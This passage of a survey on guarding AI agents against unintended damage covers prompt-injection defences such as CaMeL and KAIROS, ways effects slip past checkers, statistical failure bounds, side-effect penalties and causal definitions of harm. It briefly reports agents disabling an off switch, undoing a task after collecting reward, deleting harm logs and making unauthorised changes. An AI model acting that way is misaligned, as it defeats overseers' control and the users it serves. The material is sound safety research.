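Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary a lot. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without data policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

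In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) enforced the policies and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, an agent based on GPT-4.1 completed 82.7 percent of harmless tasks without a defence and 38.0 percent with CaMeL. The attack success rate fell from 47.0 to 0.2 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, while all 629 attacks failed.

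The policies seem to explain much of the difference. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models, it completed 67 and 71 percent with the policies off and 37.5 percent with them on. They ran only 16 tasks, three times each. The results may also depend on who measured them. The papers that report larger losses in task completion present competing systems, whereas one of Peters-Gill's co-authors helped create CaMeL.

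Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An agent may read a result and discover that another step is needed, but the program can't add one. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued as normal. A defence against one kind of accident can therefore cause another. For example, a storage program that requested files unopened since 2020 but received those unopened since 2024 could delete the wrong ones.

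Open-ended tasks make this problem worse. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks whose next steps depend on what they find along the way. With every defence it tested on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did undefended, though most of the defences had done well on AgentDojo. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own comparison on these tasks because it fixes its program in advance.

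*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planning model writes about 40 fallback branches per program, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without isolation, the isolated version solved 28 percent on the first attempt and 57 percent within five. Retrying does little to help if a storage agent deletes the wrong folder on its first attempt.

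### Effects that go around the check

Moon and Varshney's guarantee assumes that every real effect passes through the verified layer, a condition they call effect exclusivity. Their theorem doesn't cover direct calls from Python, network access by another route, interference between processes running at the same time, or faults in the operating system and hardware. Such faults can stay hidden for years, like a Linux kernel flaw that became known in April 2026 after nearly a decade. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, so that each can limit damage that the other fails to prevent.

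An effect can also pass through a check that doesn't examine the relevant part of it. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a checker that looked for destinations in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The destination fields in AgentDojo's email tool are "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", none of which were on the checker's list.

Hempel and colleagues try to close the gaps between tools by placing their monitor, KAIROS, around the agent's whole virtual machine. The monitor receives the same file operation whether the agent deletes a file with a tool, a shell command or a script it wrote itself. It can hold a deletion while the agent continues with a temporary copy of the files, so nothing becomes permanent before the monitor releases it. This guarantee assumes that the machine has no unmonitored connection to the outside and that the monitor and its host work correctly. Their benchmark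 used simulated tools connected to the monitor through an adapter, so it didn't test the virtual machine itself.

A wider boundary covers more routes, but the actions that cross it may be harder to interpret. The command delete(item) has a clear meaning, whereas a click, as Foerster and colleagues point out, could log the user in or delete data depending on what is displayed at that point on the screen. The storage gatekeeper avoids some of this difficulty because only it can change the account, so even a script must send it clear commands.

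### Every permission adds damage within the rules

An agent that can only list files does little harm to them, but it also saves no money. Each added permission makes it more useful but also lets it do damage without breaking any rule. Suppose the company has proved that the storage agent's delete command never removes an item without a verified backup.

| Added permission | Benefit | Damage that can still happen |
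|---|---|---|
| Read files | The agent can recognise duplicates | Confidential text ends up in its report |
| Move files to a slow, cheap tier | The bill falls without deletions | A file that someone needs today takes hours to retrieve |
| Delete files that have a backup | Expensive storage becomes free | A program stops working because its file is gone |
| Edit retention rules | Old files disappear automatically | The provider deletes the finance folder overnight |
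| Run any shell command | The agent can handle unexpected problems | Anything the account's permissions allow |

The company can add a rule for each kind of damage in the table, but some rules would also prevent useful work. With the last permission, the company can no longer meaningfully list the possible actions. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if an interface includes a general-purpose shell, their guarantee covers only what holds for the shell itself. This is a serious limitation for open-ended tasks, where people often want an agent because they can't predict which commands it will need.

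Several experiments have measured this trade-off. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *The Same Zero* found that a filter on the available tools stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 86.6 percent without a defence. A strict version of KAIROS, which refused everything its written policy couldn't approve, completed 42.7 percent of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. When Hempel and colleagues let a language model decide the uncertain cases, the figure rose to 85.1 percent, about the same as for an undefended agent, and attacks succeeded only 2.7 percent of the time. That is a very good result, but KAIROS guarantees only that uncertain actions can't take effect before the language model decides, not that it decides correctly.

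Garby and colleagues found a similar pattern with an agent they built in LLMbda. The agent may declare in advance that it will trust certain outside data, such as the contents of a file. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75 percent of banking tasks with this permission and 62.5 percent without it. With the permission, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking that payment because of where the data came from would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill in the same file.

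The storage agent's manager faces the same choice when deciding whether to let the agent judge which files are disposable. If the manager allows it, the gatekeeper cannot distinguish a wrong deletion from a right one, since both are permitted and both have a backup. The harm from wrong deletions then depends on how often the agent misjudges a file and whether anyone notices before the backup expires.

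## The case for bounding the probability of harm

If the storage agent is allowed to decide which files are disposable, it will sometimes be wrong. The company can't prove that the agent never misjudges a file, but it may be able to show that this happens in fewer than one job in a million. Some researchers therefore want guarantees that harm will occur less often than a stated rate, rather than guarantees that it will never occur.

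A guarantee that a language model will never cause damage is usually false, because the model's output is chosen at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one according to those probabilities. Unless the software excludes the least likely tokens, even a command to delete an archive has some tiny chance of appearing. Disks also fail at random, so even a perfect agent couldn't guarantee that every file survives.

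Knowing the accident rate also helps people make decisions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if a billion people run agents, a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times. A provider that runs a million storage jobs a year, with an accident rate of at most one in a million, should expect at most one accident a year on average, and can weigh that risk against the price of another safeguard.

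The average doesn't show whether accidents are clustered, though. All copies of the agent share the same weights, so a change in the cloud provider's software might make thousands of them fail on the same day after years without an accident.

### The rule of three

The earlier calculation for 3,000 clean trial jobs works for any number of jobs. If the agent destroys a needed file in a fraction p of its jobs, independently each time, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

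(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent jobs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, a company needs about three million jobs without a failure. If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 4.7 million jobs in total with no second failure.

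The rule also shows that some impressive safety records are weak evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that an autonomous car with a million safe test miles "probably" has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But if the rate were exactly one in a million, the car would still have a 37 percent chance of such a record. The record therefore supports their conclusion with only 63 percent confidence, and reaching 95 percent would take three million safe miles.

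Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked through the consequences for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The most critical aircraft systems may fail at most about once per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the same program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but confirming independence at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

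AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one way: a developer can run thousands of copies at once in simulated accounts. If a simulated storage job cost $2, three million of them would cost $6 million, which a large developer could afford. Making the simulated accounts resemble real ones is harder. The developer would also have to start counting test jobs from zero for each new version of the model, unless somebody could show that the update didn't affect how it handles files.

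### What a clean record assumes

Suppose the company runs its three million trials on copies of 300 accounts, 10,000 in each. If the agent fails only in accounts with a particular setting, such as a disabled recovery feature, then 10,000 jobs in one account provide little more evidence than one job. The effective sample is close to 300, so the rule of three gives a bound of one in 100.

Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to jobs drawn from the same mix as the trials. Suppose the agent wipes any account with a certain unusual character in a folder name, and this character appears in one job in ten million. Three million trials would probably include no such job, and the bound of one in a million would be correct. Then the company buys a firm that uses the character in one account in 50. The agent now destroys data in 2 percent of that firm's jobs, 20,000 times the bound,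 although nobody has changed the agent. An attacker who learned about the trigger could put it in every job.

The company can limit its claim to accounts that resemble the trial accounts and have the agent refuse the rest. But it then has to decide which accounts are similar enough, and it wouldn't have thought to check for the character.

### A cautious choice among theories

A different approach is to estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that several theories may fit the available data but disagree about what is dangerous. They compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it always adopts the most pessimistic prediction,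 it can't underestimate the danger, but a single absurd theory can block every action.

Their compromise weighs each theory by its plausibility. A theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), which data D then update by Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The result is the theory's posterior probability. Suppose the agent wants to delete a folder named "tmp", and its guardrail considers three theories.

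| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the agent deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|
| People put only rubbish in such folders | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some laboratories keep their only data there | 8% | 20% |
| The accountants keep tax records there | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is about 3.5 percent. For the cautious estimate, the guardrail multiplies the two numbers in each row and uses the chance of harm from the row with the largest product. The products are 0.0009, 0.016 and 0.018. The accountants' theory has the largest, so the estimate is 90 percent. If the agent asks more owners and their answers shift the posteriors to 95, 4.9 and 0.1 percent, the laboratory theory has the largest product and the estimate falls to 20 percent.

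Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the chance of harm under the true theory. The proof assumes that the data are independent samples from one fixed distribution, that the theories all make different predictions, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, so the company may have no way of knowing whether the theorem applies to its guardrail yet.

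The second theorem drops the requirement of independent samples, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is an upper bound on the true probability.

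With three theories that start out equally plausible and δ = 5 percent, α has to be below one in 60. In the table, the accountants' theory stays in the set when its posterior is 2 percent and drops out once it falls to 0.1 percent. But a useful guardrail would have to consider far more than three theories. With a million equally plausible ones, α would have to be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail would have to take into account nearly every theory that predicts harm, unless the data had made it extremely improbable. The bound also holds only if the true theory is among those considered.

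Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a small game. The agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and a reward above a threshold makes the machine explode, ending the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α near one, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. There are 1,024 possible lists, each equally likely at the start, so the theorem gives no guarantee when α exceeds 1 in 1,024, and keeping α within that limit reduced the agent's reward in this game.

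Small risks per action also compound, as errors in a world model do. If each action had a 10 percent chance of making the machine explode, it would explode in 93 percent of 25-action games.

The paper raises a further problem that applies to the storage agent. Suppose employees report lost files in a log, and the guardrail learns what counts as harm from that log. While the log works, the theories "the agent harmed someone" and "the log records that the agent harmed someone" make identical predictions, so no amount of data will favour the first over the second. Under the second theory, an agent that deletes the log has caused no harm. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided that tampering is harm under the first theory.

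Using the method outside a game would require computing posteriors over enormous numbers of theories, which Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate by training neural networks. They ask how to keep the agent from learning to find loopholes in such a risk estimator. This is a serious gap, because the theorems are about exact posteriors, and an error in the network could put the estimate below the true risk.

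Bengio has since made this idea part of a larger plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Such a system could then serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build Scientist AI. The paper is a design and research plan. It adds reasons to expect that a system without goals would give honest estimates, but it doesn't solve the problem of approximation error or demonstrate a bound on a working system.

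### Certificates for language model outputs

Other researchers have already computed bounds for real language models, on much narrower questions. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model gives an acceptable response to one particular prompt. It uses the model's token probabilities to build a tree of possible responses, rather than sampling them, and always extends the most probable unfinished one. A separate program, called an oracle, classifies each finished response as acceptable or not.

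Suppose the storage agent's model must decide whether to keep a folder. After some exploration, the finished responses that keep it total 96 percent probability, those that delete it total 1 percent, and unfinished responses make up the remaining 3 percent. The chance that the model deletes the folder is then between 1 and 4 percent. This interval needs no confidence level because it comes from adding the model's probabilities. Each further step narrows it, and the company can stop at any time and still have a correct interval.

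Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three risks (leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text). The prompts included instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. For toxicity, the average interval for the chance of an acceptable response was 2.2 to 23.7 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 68.4 to 90.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. Across the five models, the intervals were on average 21 to 39 percentage points wide.

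That is precise enough to tell a bad model from a better one, but far from a precision of one in a million. Wadhwa and colleagues counted a prompt as safe if the model gave acceptable responses a total probability of at least 90 percent. On the coding task, BEAVER could certify 19 to 59 of the 300 prompts as safe by this standard, depending on the model, and left 120 to 161 undecided.

The responses were also limited to 16 or 32 tokens. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next step. A storage job with 1,000 steps would be far longer. Multiplying separate bounds for each step doesn't solve the problem, because the product decays exponentially with the number of steps, as *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes for conversations.

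Researchers go back to sampling to cover many prompts. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, present C3LLM, a method for conversations in which a user tries to get dangerous information. This is misuse, but the same statistics apply to accidents. For each scenario, they link 100 related questions into a network, draw random paths through it as conversations, and have another model judge whether any response was catastrophic. From 50 conversations, they calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of a catastrophic response.

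For DeepSeek-R1, one set of cybercrime scenarios gave a median interval of 72.1 to 93.5 percent. Amazon's Nova Premier had the best result, 0 to 7.1 percent, which is what the standard formula gives for no failures in 50 conversations. (The rule of three gives 6 percent because it puts all of the 5 percent error on one side.) A perfectly safe model would have got the same interval from 50 conversations, so C3LLM is much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

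In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer a programming language for describing the range of prompts that a certificate covers. In one test, they showed models 200 simulated road scenes per scenario and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. Qwen2-VL's chance of answering correctly was between 78 and 88 percent in clear weather and between 3 and 10 percent in heavy rain. Another model, Llava, was much better in rain than in clear weather at deciding when to brake. An interval that was valid for one kind of weather was therefore badly wrong for the other.

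Chaudhary and colleagues call this kind of statistical certification the strongest attainable guarantee for real-world deployments. This may be true of a large model's behaviour on its own, but Moon and Varshney proved a stronger guarantee for the software around a model.

Low error rates seem easiest to certify for rigidly structured outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tried to certify that models' error rates stay below chosen targets. Of the 51 certificates that one standard method produced for strict targets, 47 were for producing JSON, a data format with fixed rules. For answering questions, classifying text and finding names in it, the methods certified almost nothing at targets of 10 percent or less. Judging whether a file is disposable is much more like those tasks than like producing JSON.

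### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in a billion runs will almost never appear in a test of ordinary size. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the observed rate will almost always be zero, whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the lower end of the standard confidence interval was also zero when a model produced no harmful samples. Several groups therefore try to estimate how often rare failures happen without first observing any.

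Wu and Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, asked how often a small language model, given random inputs from a stated source, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Some of their methods search for inputs that trigger the token and then correct for how unusual those inputs are. Another method splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may trigger the token even if none of the original inputs did.

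In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The searches often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so the estimate was zero. The recombination method assumes that the two parts vary independently, and when they don't, it mostly overestimates the probability.

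Parulekar and Liu propose to reach the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine stages, each occurring in a tenth of the cases that passed the previous one. Each stage is common enough to measure, and multiplying their probabilities gives the estimate. Their method beat recombination on one-layer and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted about equally, and the two nearly tied on a two-layer model. Recombination could still do better when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates. The company would probably prefer recombination's bias, since a false alarm about the archive does less harm than losing it.

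*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments. The method measures how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the chance is tiny, and tracks how the highest probability rises as the test grows. In many cases, the exponent of that probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries triggers the behaviour with probability 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 is about 10^−2.7, and for the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or one in 60. A company running this test would learn that a query it has never tried is likely to be a serious problem.

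Jones and colleagues' forecasts were fairly accurate. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the worst-query forecast across several sizes, 34 percent of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The forecast depends on only the ten worst queries in the test, and it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. It can therefore help predict risk over more queries, but it doesn't account for distribution shift. If a trigger belongs to a kind of query missing from the test, it can't be detected from the curve for the other queries.

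The newest of these methods, from September 2026, deals with random variation in a model's output for a fixed prompt. Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of the model to misbehave more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the original would write a certain harmful output once in a billion runs and the copy writes it once in 100, each appearance in the copy's samples counts as one ten-millionth of an appearance. The training doesn't need examples of the failure, which is a big advantage when nobody has seen one.

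Yang and colleagues tested this method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^−7 and 10^−9, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training the copy was counted. On the smaller model, 128 samples per estimate were enough to keep 95 percent of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10^−7 within an average factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability.

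An estimate is weaker than a bound because it can be too low without any warning. The storage agent could destroy the archive by running a delete command or by shortening a retention rule. If the altered copy learns only the first method, a modest number of samples may contain no case of the second, and the estimate will then omit the second method even if it is more common. Yang and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty and try to reduce it by penalising copies that stray too far from the original.

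Suppose the company can accept one lost archive in a million jobs, and the method gives an estimate of one in ten million. If the estimate is too low by a factor of 16, the true rate is one in 625,000, which is over the limit. The company could require an estimate below one in 16 million, but the factor of 16 comes from a small model and from events whose true probabilities the researchers could establish independently. Confirming that margin for the storage agent by ordinary sampling would take the millions of runs that the method was meant to replace.

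## Can unintended damage be defined formally?

A gatekeeper can prove that the storage agent obeys a rule, but somebody has to write the rule first. Unintended damage often comes from an effect that the rule's authors didn't think of. Even if the company protects the finance folder from delete commands and retention rules, the agent might compress it into a format that the accounting software can't open.

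A general guarantee would need a definition of damage that covers harmful effects without listing them. One proposal is to limit how much the agent changes the world, whatever the changes are.

### Measuring side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step, so that it receives

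r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight on that deviation. With a suitable β, an agent takes a slightly longer route to avoid breaking a vase, but still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward.

Their measure, relative reachability, is based on the states that the agent can no longer reach. In its simplest form, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. With |S| possible states, the deviation is

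d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method is attainable utility preservation. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could collect for goal i if it takes action a now, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

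where R(s, a) is the task reward and λ plays the same role as β. The goals can be random. Spilling paint or breaking equipment interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one that the designers should have specified. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

### A case with three files

Suppose an account holds a video, an old log and a tax record, all the same size. The agent can restore the video from a backup, but the log and the tax record have only one copy each. Each file is either present or absent, which gives eight states, and all eight stay reachable if the agent does nothing. For attainable utility, take three goals, one for each file, each worth 1 if the agent can still make that file available and 0 if it can't.

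| One command deletes | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The log | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The tax record | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The log and the tax record | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Both measures correctly treat deleting the video as harmless, although nobody told the agent which files matter. But they can't distinguish the log from the tax record. If each deletion saves the same amount, no choice of β or λ makes the agent prefer deleting the log.

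Relative reachability has another problem in larger accounts. Krakovna and colleagues designed it to penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. But in this model, the penalty for losing k files without backups is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which can't exceed 1 and is already 0.999 for ten files, so an agent that has destroyed ten files has almost no reason to spare the rest. Attainable utility avoids this if the company sets one goal per file, since each deleted file then adds the same amount to the penalty.

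Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That could protect the tax record, but somebody would again have to judge which files people need.

### What to compare with

A storage account changes even when the agent does nothing, so the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the baseline is the state of the account when the agent started. If a customer asks the company to erase her records and an employee begins to do so, the agent receives a penalty for this change unless it stops the employee. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated such interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. With this baseline, agents using either of the two measures took the dish off the belt.

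Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline solved the sushi problem but created a new one. In a second test, the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a storage agent told to rescue files from a disk due for erasure could move them, report success and then move them back.

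Both teams prefer to compare each action with doing nothing for just that step. This baseline removed both problems in the tests, but it can miss delayed damage. If the storage agent shortens a retention rule in the afternoon, no file disappears until night, and by then the shorter rule is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without the action, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards. The simulation has to include the software that applies the retention rules, so the accuracy of the measure depends on the world model.

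Turner and colleagues give an example of how large the error can be. An agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty before scaling is only 1, because it could have waited and disabled the switch at the second step. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. With the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments, that penalty is 250. The version of their agent without a world model did disable the switch.

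Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road crashes if nobody steers, so a driving agent whose effects are compared with doing nothing receives no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. A similar problem arises for a storage agent halfway through moving a file, since stopping there could damage the file.

Turner and colleagues penalise increases in what the agent can achieve as well as decreases. Otherwise the agent could hide, without penalty, from people who want to switch it off, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. But this also penalises useful changes. The storage agent would be penalised for freeing 500 terabytes, as it was asked to, because the free space makes it easier to store other things.

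A penalty also isn't a guarantee, because a large enough reward outweighs it. The company could instead have the gatekeeper enforce a limit on d, but a limit strict enough to protect one tax record would also protect every old log.

### From SafeLife to office work

Researchers developed these measures in grids with a few dozen states. SafeLife, a much harder benchmark, builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described avoiding side effects as "a large and unsolved problem".

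In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build or remove patterns in SafeLife and measured how much they disturbed green cells unrelated to the task. In a task where new cells appeared at random, an agent with the attainable utility penalty earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. The penalty worked less well in two other tasks. In one, it prevented only a quarter of the side effects. In the other, the agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent and still caused 63 percent of its side effects. When the researchers raised λ, the penalty's weight, far enough, the agent stopped moving.

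These were good results for a method that used a single auxiliary goal and no information about green cells. But the researchers knew that the green cells mattered and counted only those cells in their score, whereas nobody has marked which files in a company's account matter.

Newer tests of language model agents often define side effects as changes the agent was not authorised to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a set A of authorised changes. If W is the set of changes the agent makes, the collateral damage is everything in W that is not in A. For instance, if an agent is told to move one meeting and cancels the whole series, the cancellation is collateral damage.

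Eleven models, none among the newest, made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 percent. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where any change before asking for clarification counted as a violation. On clear requests, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

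A program can check this definition exactly, which makes it attractive for proofs. But *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges that it measures whether the agent stayed within its permissions, not whether anyone was harmed. For example, a manager who authorises the deletion of old backups also authorises the deletion of any tax records in them. Someone also had to write the set A for every task.

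AI judges aren't yet a reliable alternative. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), ten models classified mistakes that agents made in long computer tasks. GPT-5.5 was the best at recognising bad side effects, but correctly labelled only 24.1 percent of them, compared with 77.7 percent of critical mistakes. It may have detected some of the others but put them in the wrong category.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add a statistical guarantee to the idea behind attainable utility preservation. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each proposed action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores and the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each action, the system adjusts the weight of the penalty:

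λ(new) = λ(old) + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss from the last action, between 0 and 1, α is the average loss people will accept, and η is the step size. If α is 0.01, a loss of 1 raises λ as much as 99 harmless actions lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays within α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that a sufficiently cautious setting eventually prevents losses.

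This guarantee makes no assumption about which situations are typical, but it covers only losses that somebody records. If the storage agent destroys a tax record that nobody will need for five years, the system counts the action as harmless and becomes slightly less cautious.

### Harm compared with what?

Measures of change don't show whether anyone is worse off. Two groups have tried to define harm itself using causal models. These are sets of equations that describe how each fact depends on others, and therefore what would have happened if one had been different.

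Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under a default action. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

h = Σ P(the default would have led to y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over all outcomes y* and U is the affected person's utility. Suppose a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80 percent survive. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The survival rates are identical, but half of the people whom the second drug kills would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the second drug has an expected harm of 0.1 and the first has none. Survival statistics alone can't reveal this difference, so the calculation needs a causal model.

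Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, instead of a default action. An action harms a person if

1. the person's utility is below d, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion of cause than "it wouldn't have happened otherwise", because other facts can be held fixed as they actually were. Suppose the storage agent deletes a file at 5 p.m. that a retention rule would have deleted at midnight. Under Richens and colleagues' basic formula, with inaction as the default, there is no harm the next morning, since the file would have been gone anyway. The gatekeeper's specification in the earlier example gives the same result. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the retention rule did not delete the file. On that assumption,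 the file would have survived without the agent, so the agent harmed the file's owner if d includes having the file.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a second version of their formula, which counts only selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this version includes no principle for selecting the paths.

The two definitions also disagree about failures to help. Suppose the agent could copy a folder but doesn't, because nobody has asked it to. An employee then deletes the only copy by mistake. For the employee's mistake to count as harm, d must be higher than the owner's utility after the loss. But then the agent's failure to make a copy also meets both conditions. Richens and colleagues, whose example is golf clubs that would have scared off a robber, consider it wrong to count such a failure as harm. Their formula assigns the agent no harm if making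 no copy is the default action.

A similar problem arises when somebody else repairs the damage. If an agent deletes a database and the cloud provider restores it, as happened to PocketOS, the company may end up no worse off than d, apart from the disruption. The loss of data is then not a harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition, but the deletion can still count as one under the formula with selected paths.

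Beckers and colleagues offer their own counterexample, in which a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction. If the standard prescription is the default action, it causes no harm under Richens and colleagues' formula. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that one can choose "no drug" instead.

That is a reasonable reply, but it leaves the choice of default to whoever writes the specification. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because people disagree about defaults. For example, refusing to tip a waiter seems harmful where tipping is customary but not where nobody expects a tip. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a ban on causing harm might require the storage agent to back up every file it could save. With Richens and colleagues' default of inaction, the agent could leave files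 on a failing disk without violating the specification.

### What Nayebi's theorems promise

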